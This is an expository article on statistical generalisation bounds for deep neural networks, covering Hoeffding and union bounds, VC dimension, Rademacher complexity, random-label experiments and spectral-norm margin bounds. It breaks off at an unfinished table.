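# Worst-case generalisation bounds for deep neural networks: what they guarantee, what they do not, and whether they can certify reliance on real features

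## What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the share of mistakes a trained model would make on new examples from the same source as its training examples. The limit holds with a stated probability. Researchers have proved such bounds since the early 1970s, first for simple classifiers and later for deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks are the hard case because many have enough parameters to fit their training examples whatever the labels, yet they often do well on new examples. A small bound for such a network would guarantee, with the stated probability, that its error rate is low. Whether it would also show that the network relies on features truly relevant to the task depends on exactly what the theorem guarantees.

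### Errors, gap and confidence

Take a network that labels photographs as cats or dogs. The theory assumes a *distribution* $D$, a fixed but unknown random process that produces pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. The training set $S$ consists of $n$ pairs drawn independently from $D$, which makes the sample *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d. A *loss function* scores each prediction. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Choosing this loss means treating all mistakes alike, even when some are more harmful than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000.

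With the zero-one loss, a model $h$ has two error rates:

$$L(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y], \qquad \hat L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

$L(h)$ is the *population error*, the share of mistakes on fresh examples from $D$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $D$. $\hat L_S(h)$ is the *training error*, which anyone with the training set can count. The *generalisation gap* is $L(h) - \hat L_S(h)$. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalisation bound as a statement of the form

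$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,L(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \varepsilon(n,\delta)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The bound adds $\varepsilon$ to the training error to cover possible overfitting, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework is known as "probably approximately correct" learning, where "approximately" refers to the error that remains and "probably" refers to $\delta$.

The probability here is over samples. Suppose a thousand laboratories each draw their own sample from $D$ and compute the bound for the same fixed model with $\delta = 0.05$. The population error is the same for all of them, but the sample error varies. On average, at most fifty laboratories will compute a limit below the population error, and none of them can tell this from its own sample. Seldin warns that writing the inequality in the customary way, as a ceiling on $L(h)$, makes it easy to forget that the sample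 error is the random quantity. The 95% confidence also does not mean that the model is right on 95% of future inputs. A limit of 10% at 95% confidence allows the model to be wrong on one input in ten, and those errors may all fall on the same kind of input.

### One predictor, fixed in advance

The simplest case is a predictor that someone fixed before drawing the sample. Its losses then behave like flips of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $L(h)$, and the task is to estimate the bias from $n$ flips. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the flips mislead:

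$$\Pr\big[L(h) - \hat L_S(h) \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof starts with the exponential of $\lambda$ times the total deviation, where $\lambda > 0$. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $m/t$), a bound on the mean of this exponential gives a bound on the probability of a large deviation. Since the losses are independent, the mean is a product of $n$ means, each at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for a loss between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ minimises the resulting bound and gives the exponent above.

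Without independence, the product step fails and the conclusion can be false. If all 10,000 examples were copies of a single random one, a model with a population error of 50% would have a measured error of either 0% or 100%, which is off by 50 points in both cases.

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

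For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Raising the confidence by lowering $\delta$ to one in a million increases the margin only to 2.6 points. Halving the margin at a fixed $\delta$ takes four times as many examples.

This is the guarantee that a held-out test set provides, meaning a set of labelled examples kept apart from training. It holds however the model was trained, because the model does not depend on the test examples. The formula does not include the number of parameters, the architecture or the training method, so bounds from validation data are numerically tight for deep networks in general, as *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) pointed out. A tighter bound than Hoeffding's is available because the number of mistakes a fixed classifier makes follows a binomial distribution exactly. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes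 Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) sets out John Langford's method of inverting that distribution by computer. For a model with no mistakes on 10,000 test examples, the exact calculation limits the population error to about 0.03% at 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%.

### Why the margin fails for a chosen model

The same formula does not hold for the training error. Seldin explains why with an analogy. A selector asks each archer for one trial shot and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Training likewise selects a model for its low training error, which may also be due to luck.

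In the proof, the losses had mean $L(h)$ because $h$ did not depend on the sample. A trained model does depend on it, since replacing one training example with a new one may change which model the procedure returns. Relative to the chosen model, the training examples therefore no longer resemble future ones.

Another of Seldin's examples, with numbers added here, shows how bad this can get. A university has 20,000 students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The family of candidate models contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to IDs, and the training set is 10,000 random draws. Some model in the family has zero training error. Hoeffding's margin, wrongly applied, would put its population error below 1.2%. But at least half of the students are missing from the sample, and the model's predictions for them are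 no better than chance, so its expected error is at least 25%.

A model's test score is biased if the test data helped select the model, as when a team tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes the result, tests a neural network on the same data and keeps the better of the two. In cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the data, the training sets overlap. Gorriz (2026) notes in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that this makes the gaps measured on the different portions depend on one another, so a bound cannot treat them as independent evidence.

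### Paying for the choice

The repair is to demand a guarantee for every candidate at once. Let $H$ be a finite family of models, fixed before anyone looks at the data, with $|H|$ members. For each member, the chance of a sample that flatters it by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the *union bound*, and it limits the chance that the sample flatters any member at all to $|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $h$ in $H$ simultaneously,

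$$L(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The inequality holds for every model in the family, so it holds for whichever one the training procedure returns, however it finds that model. *Uniform convergence* is the requirement that the two errors be close for a whole set of models at once. The square root is now a *complexity penalty*, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the logarithm of the family's size as the penalty for searching through the family.

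Choosing among a modest number of models adds little to the margin. With a test set of 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for a single model, 1.9 for the best of 100 finished models, and 2.9 for the best of a million. The list of candidates must be complete before the test begins.

A neural network stored on a computer also belongs to a finite family. If it has $p$ parameters of $b$ bits each, the family has $2^{pb}$ members and $\ln|H| = pb\ln 2$. A network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits has $\ln|H| \approx 5{,}545$. With 60,000 training examples, the size of the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits, and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is about 0.22. If the network fits the training set perfectly, its population error is at most 22%. This bound is loose, but it is far below the 90% error of guessing among ten digits.

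A network with one million parameters of 32 bits has $\ln|H| \approx 22$ million, and the penalty is about 13.6. The theorem then limits the error to 1,360%. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) uses the usual term, *vacuous*, for a bound above 100%, which every model satisfies. A bound worse than guessing should also be called vacuous. This network is tiny by current standards, but it would need about 1.1 billion training examples to bring the penalty down to 0.1.

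If the model fits the training set perfectly, the theorem only has to exclude the event that a bad model makes no mistakes on the whole sample. The penalty then becomes $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, without the square root. It falls from 22% to about 9% for the small network but rises to 370 for the large one, so this refinement doesn't help the network that needs a tighter bound.

Both results depend on the number of bits in the model's description per training example. In the square-root version, the penalty stays below 1 only if this ratio is less than about 2.9. The ratio is 0.13 for the small network and 533 for the large one. *From Approximation to Emergence* interprets the finite-family bound as a form of Occam's principle, under which a model with a short description is unlikely to encode arbitrary labels.

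A vacuous bound is not evidence that the network generalises badly. In the birthday example, the penalty is at least 0.83, while the argument about unseen students only shows an error of at least 0.25, and both can be true. The union bound adds the failure chances of all members as if no two failures ever coincided, but networks that differ in the last bit of one parameter make nearly the same predictions and are misleading on nearly the same samples. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) calls the method crude for this reason, and adds that the proof fails for continuous families, which need other tools.

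### Worst case over what?

People use "worst-case" in several senses for these bounds. Hoeffding's inequality is worst-case over *data distributions* because it holds for every $D$, with no assumptions about what photographs look like. The union bound is also worst-case over *models in a family*, since it has to hold even for the model whose error on the sample falls furthest below its true error. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, write that "worst-case theories" cannot explain how well networks perform, and by this they mean bounds over everything an architecture can compute. A theorem can also cover only *the models visited in training*. That set may be far smaller, and the penalty may be too, but the guarantee then depends on how the training ran.

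A worst-case guarantee over *future conditions* is a different requirement. Dziugaite and colleagues take its form from the literature on robust prediction. Given a set $\mathcal{F}$ of environments, each with its own distribution, a model's robust error is its largest error in any of them. For a medical classifier, $\mathcal{F}$ might be a list of hospitals. A theorem that holds for every distribution $D$ does not bound this error, because it assumes that the training sample and the future data come from the same $D$. It covers a classifier trained and used at the same hospital, whichever hospital that is, but not one trained at hospital A and used at hospital B.

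### Predicting, explaining, certifying

Much of the disagreement about whether generalisation bounds are any good comes from people wanting different things from them.

A *prediction* of the error should be close to the true value, but it may be too high or too low. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes an empirical technique for estimating the error very precisely from unlabelled data, without a complexity penalty. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* also requires predictions to change in the right direction when, for instance, an engineer changes the architecture or the optimisation algorithm.

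Explaining a small error means finding the property of the data, the architecture or the training that makes it small. Nagarajan asks why networks generalise even though they are overparameterised and fit their training data to zero error. A held-out test does not provide this kind of explanation. Dziugaite and colleagues call the test-set bound "essentially silent" when viewed as a theory, because it depends on every detail of one set of learned weights. Bounds that depend only on the architecture are general enough to count as theories, but they fail to predict what happens when a network becomes wider or deeper.

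To *certify* a model is to compute an upper limit on its error that holds at a stated confidence. This requires a valid theorem and a small limit, but no insight into why the model generalises. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) treats certification as a goal in its own right and uses all the available data both to train the network and to certify it, so no labelled examples have to be held back. However, a held-out test with 10,000 examples gives a margin of 1.2 points, which is hard for any such certificate to beat.

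A tight bound can guarantee a small error without explaining why the error is small. A vacuous bound may still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise, and so point towards an explanation.

### The same source

All of these guarantees, including the held-out test, assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin lists this alongside the i.i.d. assumption and says his results are invalid unless both hold. His example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. A person can read the English in both, but the model's accuracy may change dramatically.

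The assumption enters through the definition of $L(h)$, which is an average only over $D$. No term in the formulas measures how much the data the model is used on differ from the data collected. A billion more articles from the *Journal* would shrink the margin for *Journal* articles almost to zero but would put no limit on the error on Twitter. Limiting that error requires a further assumption about how the two sources are related, which a sample from only one of them cannot confirm.

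## Bounds on everything a network could compute

The penalty for a finite family grows with the number of its members, even though most of them barely differ. For a given sample, the relevant count is the number of different ways the family can label it, which can be small even when the family is infinite.

### Counting labellings

A straight line in the plane can label the points on one side "+" and those on the other side "−". Three points not on one line have eight possible labellings, each produced by some line. A family *shatters* a set of points if it produces every labelling of the set. Lines shatter no set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, and if the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The *VC dimension* of a family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and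 Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters, so for lines in the plane it is 3.

Once a set has more points than a family's VC dimension, the number of labellings the family can produce grows slowly with the number of points. For 100 points in the plane, no three of them on one line, straight lines can produce 9,902 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings. In general, a family of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ labellings of $m \ge d$ points.

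Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this count into a bound in 1971. Their proof replaces the population error with the error on an imaginary second sample of $n$ examples. Only the family's labellings of $2n$ points then matter, and the union bound runs over those. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in the family,

$$L(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)} .$$

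This worst-case bound holds for every data distribution and every model in the family. For lines, with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 16 percentage points. In general, the penalty falls below 100 points only when there are at least about 44 examples per unit of VC dimension.

Uniform convergence over all distributions holds for a family of classifiers if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that the dimension measures the family as a whole, and that a parameter count can be a poor guide to it. The classifiers given by the sign of $\sin \alpha x$ have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension. Even the best classifier in a small family may perform poorly. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls this part of the error the approximation error, and more data does not reduce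 it.

### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

Most of these networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs $\max\{0, x\}$. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between $c\,WL\log(W/L)$ and $C\,WL\log W$ for some constants $c$ and $C$. Their lower bound comes from a network that stores labels as the binary digits of its weights. Its first layer selects a weight, and the later layers read off the digit that the input specifies.

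They also give an upper bound with explicit constants. Let $W_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to $i$, let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$, and let $R = \sum_i i\,k_i$. For ReLU networks,

$$\mathrm{VCdim} \le L + \Big(\sum_{i} W_i\Big)\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big).$$

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on colour images of 28 by 28 pixels. With a single output for a two-class task, this network has 1.73 million parameters. The sum of the $W_i$ is then 6.13 million and $R$ is 3,076, which limits the VC dimension to about 116 million. The penalty then drops below 1 only at about 5 billion examples, and the training set had 50,000.

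Counting stored bits gives a tighter upper limit. A family that shatters $d$ points has at least $2^d$ members, so the same network stored at 32 bits per parameter has a VC dimension of at most 55 million. Both limits are far too large to give a useful bound, though the true VC dimension of this architecture could be much smaller.

### Fitting random signs

The VC dimension depends on the hardest set of points anyone could choose. *Rademacher complexity* uses the inputs actually in the sample. Give each input $x_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, by flipping a fair coin, and find the model in the family whose outputs, also $+1$ or $-1$, agree best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of that best agreement over all coin flips:

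$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

It is 0 for a single fixed model, which agrees with random signs only half the time, and 1 for a family that can match every pattern. The corresponding bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $h$ in the family:

$$L(h) \le \hat L_S(h) + \hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

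The true labels affect only the training error in the bound. The complexity term depends on the family of functions and the inputs, so replacing all the labels doesn't change it.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. In one condition, they gave every training image a random class and kept it fixed throughout training. They used the same networks as for the true labels, and the same settings for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights in small steps on batches of examples.

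On CIFAR10 they trained small versions of two image-recognition networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They also removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers, from one copy of Inception. These are the accuracies in per cent without explicit regularisation, meaning without measures added to limit overfitting:

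| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Test accuracy on random labels was necessarily at chance. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, though nobody had tuned the settings for that task.

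Regularisation did not change these results much. The team tested *data augmentation* (training on randomly altered copies of the images), *weight decay* (a pull towards small weights) and *dropout* (switching off random units during training). Without augmentation and weight decay, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but accuracy was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

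### What follows for bounds on a whole family

The experiment closely resembles the definition of Rademacher complexity. It differs in using ten classes and a single draw of labels, but neither difference matters much. Grouping the ten classes into two sets of five, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, turns the random classes into fair coin flips, and a network that fits the classes also fits the signs. Changing one sign moves the best agreement by at most $2/n$, so with 50,000 images the best agreement on a single draw is very unlikely to be far above the average. A perfect fit on one draw therefore puts the Rademacher complexity of the two-class family above 0.98, at 95% confidence.

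The complexity term is the same for the true labels, because neither the images nor the family has changed. The network trained on true labels has zero training error, so the bound on its error is at least 0.98, which is vacuous for a two-class task. A similar argument applies to the VC dimension. A family with a dimension well below 25,000 can produce only a negligible share of the possible labellings of 50,000 images, so it would almost certainly have failed to fit random labels. At a dimension of 25,000, the VC penalty for 50,000 examples is about 3.

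Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the set of models training can reach, taken over all possible labels, is also large, because the same training procedure produced the random-label networks. This answers the objection that training reaches only a small part of what the architecture can express.

This argument rules out only useful bounds on the whole family. A network trained on true labels has different weights from one trained on random labels, so a penalty computed from the trained weights could be small for the first and large for the second. Sterkenburg and colleagues note Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiment does not yet rule out classical data-dependent bounds.

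They also argue that label noise must make bounds on the gap vacuous, because if a share $q$ of labels is unpredictable, any model that fits the training set perfectly has a gap of at least $q$, however much data there is. That goes too far if "vacuous" means no better than guessing, since with 5% noise, a bound of 6% on the population error would be very informative.

The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that decision trees can memorise random data and still generalise on real data. Nobody finds this mysterious, because the tree grown on random data is visibly larger. They also construct a linear model with six weights and four training examples that can fit random data and still generalise on real data. In the "real" data set, each example has one feature of its own and one that all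 the examples share. Gradient descent from zero gives a weight of 0.8 to the shared feature and 0.2 to each training example's own feature, and the trained model predicts $-0.8$ for a held-out example whose label is $-1$. In the "random" data set, the shared feature is absent and the prediction is 0. The training error is zero in both cases, so the training error and the model family together cannot determine how well the model generalises.

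### The lookup-table test

A simple test shows in advance that many bounds must fail. The *lookup-table predictor* returns the stored label for each training example and a wrong label for every other input. Its training error is zero, and if each input has one correct label, its population error is the probability that a fresh input is not in the training set.

Suppose a bound adds the same penalty to the training error of every model it covers, including the lookup-table predictor. That predictor has zero training error, so whenever the bound holds, the penalty must be at least as large as the predictor's population error. For photographs, this error is close to 1, because new photographs almost never match a stored one pixel for pixel. The bound therefore also adds a penalty close to 1 to the trained network's training error, however good the network is.

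In the birthday example of the previous section, the sample misses about 61% of the students on average. The family of predictors in that example includes the lookup table, so no uniform penalty could be much below 0.61, however good the proof. A smaller penalty has to depend on something that distinguishes the trained network from the lookup table.

### When the data repeat

The test has no force if a fresh example is probably already in the table. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, proved a bound for that situation which ignores the model completely. It uses the Rényi entropy of the data distribution $Q$,

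$$H_\alpha(Q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_z Q(z)^\alpha ,$$

which is roughly the logarithm of the number of different examples that occur with appreciable probability. If $N$ examples are equally likely, it is $\ln N$. The theorem covers every deterministic learning algorithm whose output depends only on how often each example occurs in the sample, whatever the order. Such an algorithm returns at most one model for each table of counts, so the proof applies a weighted union bound to the tables, with more weight on the likelier ones. The main term of the resulting bound on the gap is about

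$$\sqrt{\frac{3\,\kappa\ln n}{2n}}, \qquad \kappa = \min_{0\le\alpha\le1} n^{\alpha}e^{(1-\alpha)H_\alpha(Q)} .$$

The bound passes the test, as it must, since an algorithm that returns the lookup-table predictor satisfies its conditions. With 1,000 equally likely examples and a sample of a million, the full formula limits the gap to about 0.25 at 95% confidence. A sample that large almost certainly contains every example, in which case the lookup-table predictor makes no mistakes.

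The bound is vacuous for photographs. $\kappa$ is at least the expected number of distinct examples in the sample, so if almost all of 50,000 images are distinct, $\kappa$ is close to 50,000 and the bound exceeds 4, or 400%. Suzuki and Wang call their bound non-vacuous in a different sense, meaning that for many distributions it tends to zero as the sample grows.

Suzuki and Wang also offer their theorem as an explanation of the random-label experiment. Random labels from ten classes add $\ln 10$ to the entropy, which raises the bound. This change is in the right direction, but for CIFAR10 the bound is already above 400% with the true labels, so the increase explains little. The theorem also leaves out stochastic gradient descent, which Zhang and colleagues used in the experiment. Suzuki and Wang concede that measuring the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as successful learning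 does, so in practice their theory cannot explain why existing models succeed.

### No free lunch

If every labelling of the inputs is possible, a sample gives no information about the labels of inputs outside it. The *no-free-lunch theorem* turns this into a lower bound on error. For any learning algorithm, any task with $p$ possible labels, and any training set size up to half the number of possible inputs, some distribution with a perfectly consistent labelling makes the algorithm's expected population error at least $(p-1)/2p$. This bound is 25% for two labels and 45% for ten.

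The proof extends the birthday example's argument about unseen students to $p$ labels. With $2n$ equally likely inputs, a sample of $n$ examples misses at least half of them, and a prediction for a missing input is wrong with probability $(p-1)/p$ on average over all labellings. At least one labelling must be at least as bad as this average. Suzuki and Wang add that the problem remains when the entropy is capped, because the same construction works for any sample size up to half the effective number of inputs the cap allows.

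David Wolpert's older versions of the No Free Lunch theorem concern averages over all target functions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by the possible target functions. The inner product in effect measures how well the algorithm's inductive bias matches the functions that actually occur.

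No algorithm is guaranteed to have small error on every distribution. But the proof uses a labelling chosen to make the algorithm fail, so the theorem does not show that neural networks are a bad choice for photographs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is an empirical claim, which the theorem neither supports nor contradicts. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) objects to the sceptical conclusion that all algorithms are equally unjustified. It argues that the theorems assume that algorithms are purely data-driven, whereas standard methods such as minimising the training error also need a family of models, which the user chooses.

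The theorem is also compatible with generalisation bounds that hold for every distribution. Such a bound limits the error in terms of the mistakes observed, which may be many. On a labelling that defeats the algorithm, a held-out test would still be valid and would very probably show a high error.

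## Bounds computed from the trained weights

A penalty can distinguish a trained network from a lookup table only if it depends on the trained weights. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss an example for linear classifiers, the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training point. If all inputs have length at most $\rho$ and some boundary keeps every possible input at least $r$ away, the population error is at most about $(\rho/r)^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, so it can be small even for a classifier with a million weights.

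When a wide gap separates the classes, the boundary can tilt slightly without changing how any training example is classified. A coarse description of the weights is then enough, and there are far fewer coarse descriptions than exact ones. The same idea applies to a network if its answers are confident and its outputs change little when its weights change.

### Margins and norms

A classifying network $f$ gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Its *margin* on an example $(x,y)$ is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

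$$f(x)_y - \max_{j\neq y} f(x)_j .$$

The margin is positive when the answer is correct, and a larger margin means a more confident answer. But multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any predicted label. Nagarajan explains that a valid bound must therefore divide the margin by some measure of the weights' size.

The *spectral norm* $\|W\|_2$ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the whole network can stretch the difference between two inputs. The *Frobenius norm* $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The *distance from initialisation* is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the trained weights and the random initial weights.

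### Two bounds

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined these quantities. Take a ReLU network with layers $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and inputs of length at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every such network and every $\gamma>0$,

$$L(f)\le \hat L_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

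$$R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

$\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ raises this share but lowers the penalty, and the user may choose $\gamma$ after training. The product in $R$ measures how sensitive the output can be to its input. The sum measures how far each layer has moved from a reference matrix $M_i$, which can be zero or the initial weights but must not depend on the training data. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms, so the formula as written does not give a percentage.

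Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a related bound for networks with at most $w$ units per layer:

$$L(f)\le \hat L_\gamma(f)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2w\ln(dw)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{dn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right).$$

Their proof adds random noise to the weights and finds how much it can add before an output moves by more than $\gamma/4$. The layers' norms multiply because the earlier layers stretch the signal entering a given layer, and the later layers stretch any change made there. A general theorem about randomly perturbed networks (PAC-Bayes) then converts the amount of noise into a bound on the error. Both teams agree that the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is at least as tight as this one, up to constant and logarithmic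 factors.

### Why depth is expensive

If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 32 for five layers, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. Each extra layer doubles the product, and because the penalty shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting that doubling takes four times as much data.

If every layer doubles every vector, the margins and the product of the spectral norms grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The bound becomes looser when the product includes stretching that the data never undergo. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Ten such pairs of layers return any non-negative input unchanged, but their spectral norms multiply to about a million.

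Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the Rademacher complexity of the family of ReLU networks with a given product of norms grows in proportion to that product. A bound that covers the whole family must therefore include the product, though a bound that uses more information about the trained network might not have to.

The other factors can also be large. For five layers of 1,024 by 1,024 independent random weights, 60,000 examples and $M_i=0$, the sum in $R$, including its exponent, is about 5,700. Even if $B$ times the product of norms equalled the margin, which is close to the best possible case, the main term would be about 23, or 2,300%, before constants and logarithms. Setting $M_i$ to the initial weights helps only if training moves the weights a small distance.

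Neyshabur and colleagues worked out when their bound could improve on one based on the VC dimension. In the most favourable case, the ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2$, which roughly counts the directions in which a layer acts strongly, must be well below the network's width divided by its depth, $w/d$. For five layers of 1,024 units, $w/d$ is about 205, while the ratio for a random square matrix of this size is about 256.

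### Telling true labels from random ones

These bounds do change when the labels are randomised. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR10 without regularisation, using either true or random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but once divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, so the bound was larger. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

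Weight decay did not visibly change the normalised margins. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) lists weight decay as a way to reduce spectral complexity, but reducing it tightens the bound only if the margins do not shrink along with it.

### The bounds grow with more data

More training data should reduce both the error and any bound that explains it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks of depth five and width 1,024 by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1, and stopped when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. They set $\gamma=10$ in both bounds, measured distances from the initial weights and left out logarithmic factors.

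Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while both bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, unlike the older VC bounds, which fall as the data increase. At these rates, doubling the data cuts the error by about 26% and raises the two bounds by about 60%. Both formulas divide by $\sqrt n$, but their numerators grew faster, because the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$ and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$.

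Choosing a larger $\gamma$ does not fix this. Nagarajan and Kolter set $\gamma$ to the median margin, which already puts the first term of the bound at 50%, and the penalty still grew as $n^{0.48}$. Moving the reference point doesn't look promising either, because networks trained from the same initial weights on different samples also ended up farther apart as $n$ grew.

The result depends on how the network was trained. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, while the test error fell faster, as $n^{-0.44}$. For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost flat. Larger batches improve the bounds' dependence on $n$. With $n$ fixed at 16,384, they also lowered the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, even though test error rose slightly.

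Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small batches add noise to the weights, and that this noise hardly affects predictions on new inputs. They then attribute the problem to uniform convergence itself and prove that it can fail. The measurements alone show only that these norms poorly summarise what the networks learned.

### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound above 100% might still correctly rank networks by how well they generalise. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment used CIFAR10 and three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), giving 2,187 combinations. All networks were trained to nearly the same training loss, so that differences in that loss could not be used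 to predict which networks generalised better.

They scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$. Each pair of networks counts as $+1$ if the measure ranks them in the same order as their generalisation gaps and $-1$ if it reverses the order, and $\tau$ is the average over all pairs. A measure can do well on $\tau$ by tracking a single setting. One that captured only depth and was otherwise random would get 0.362. They therefore also computed $\Psi$, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure would get 0.11 on $\Psi$.

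| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
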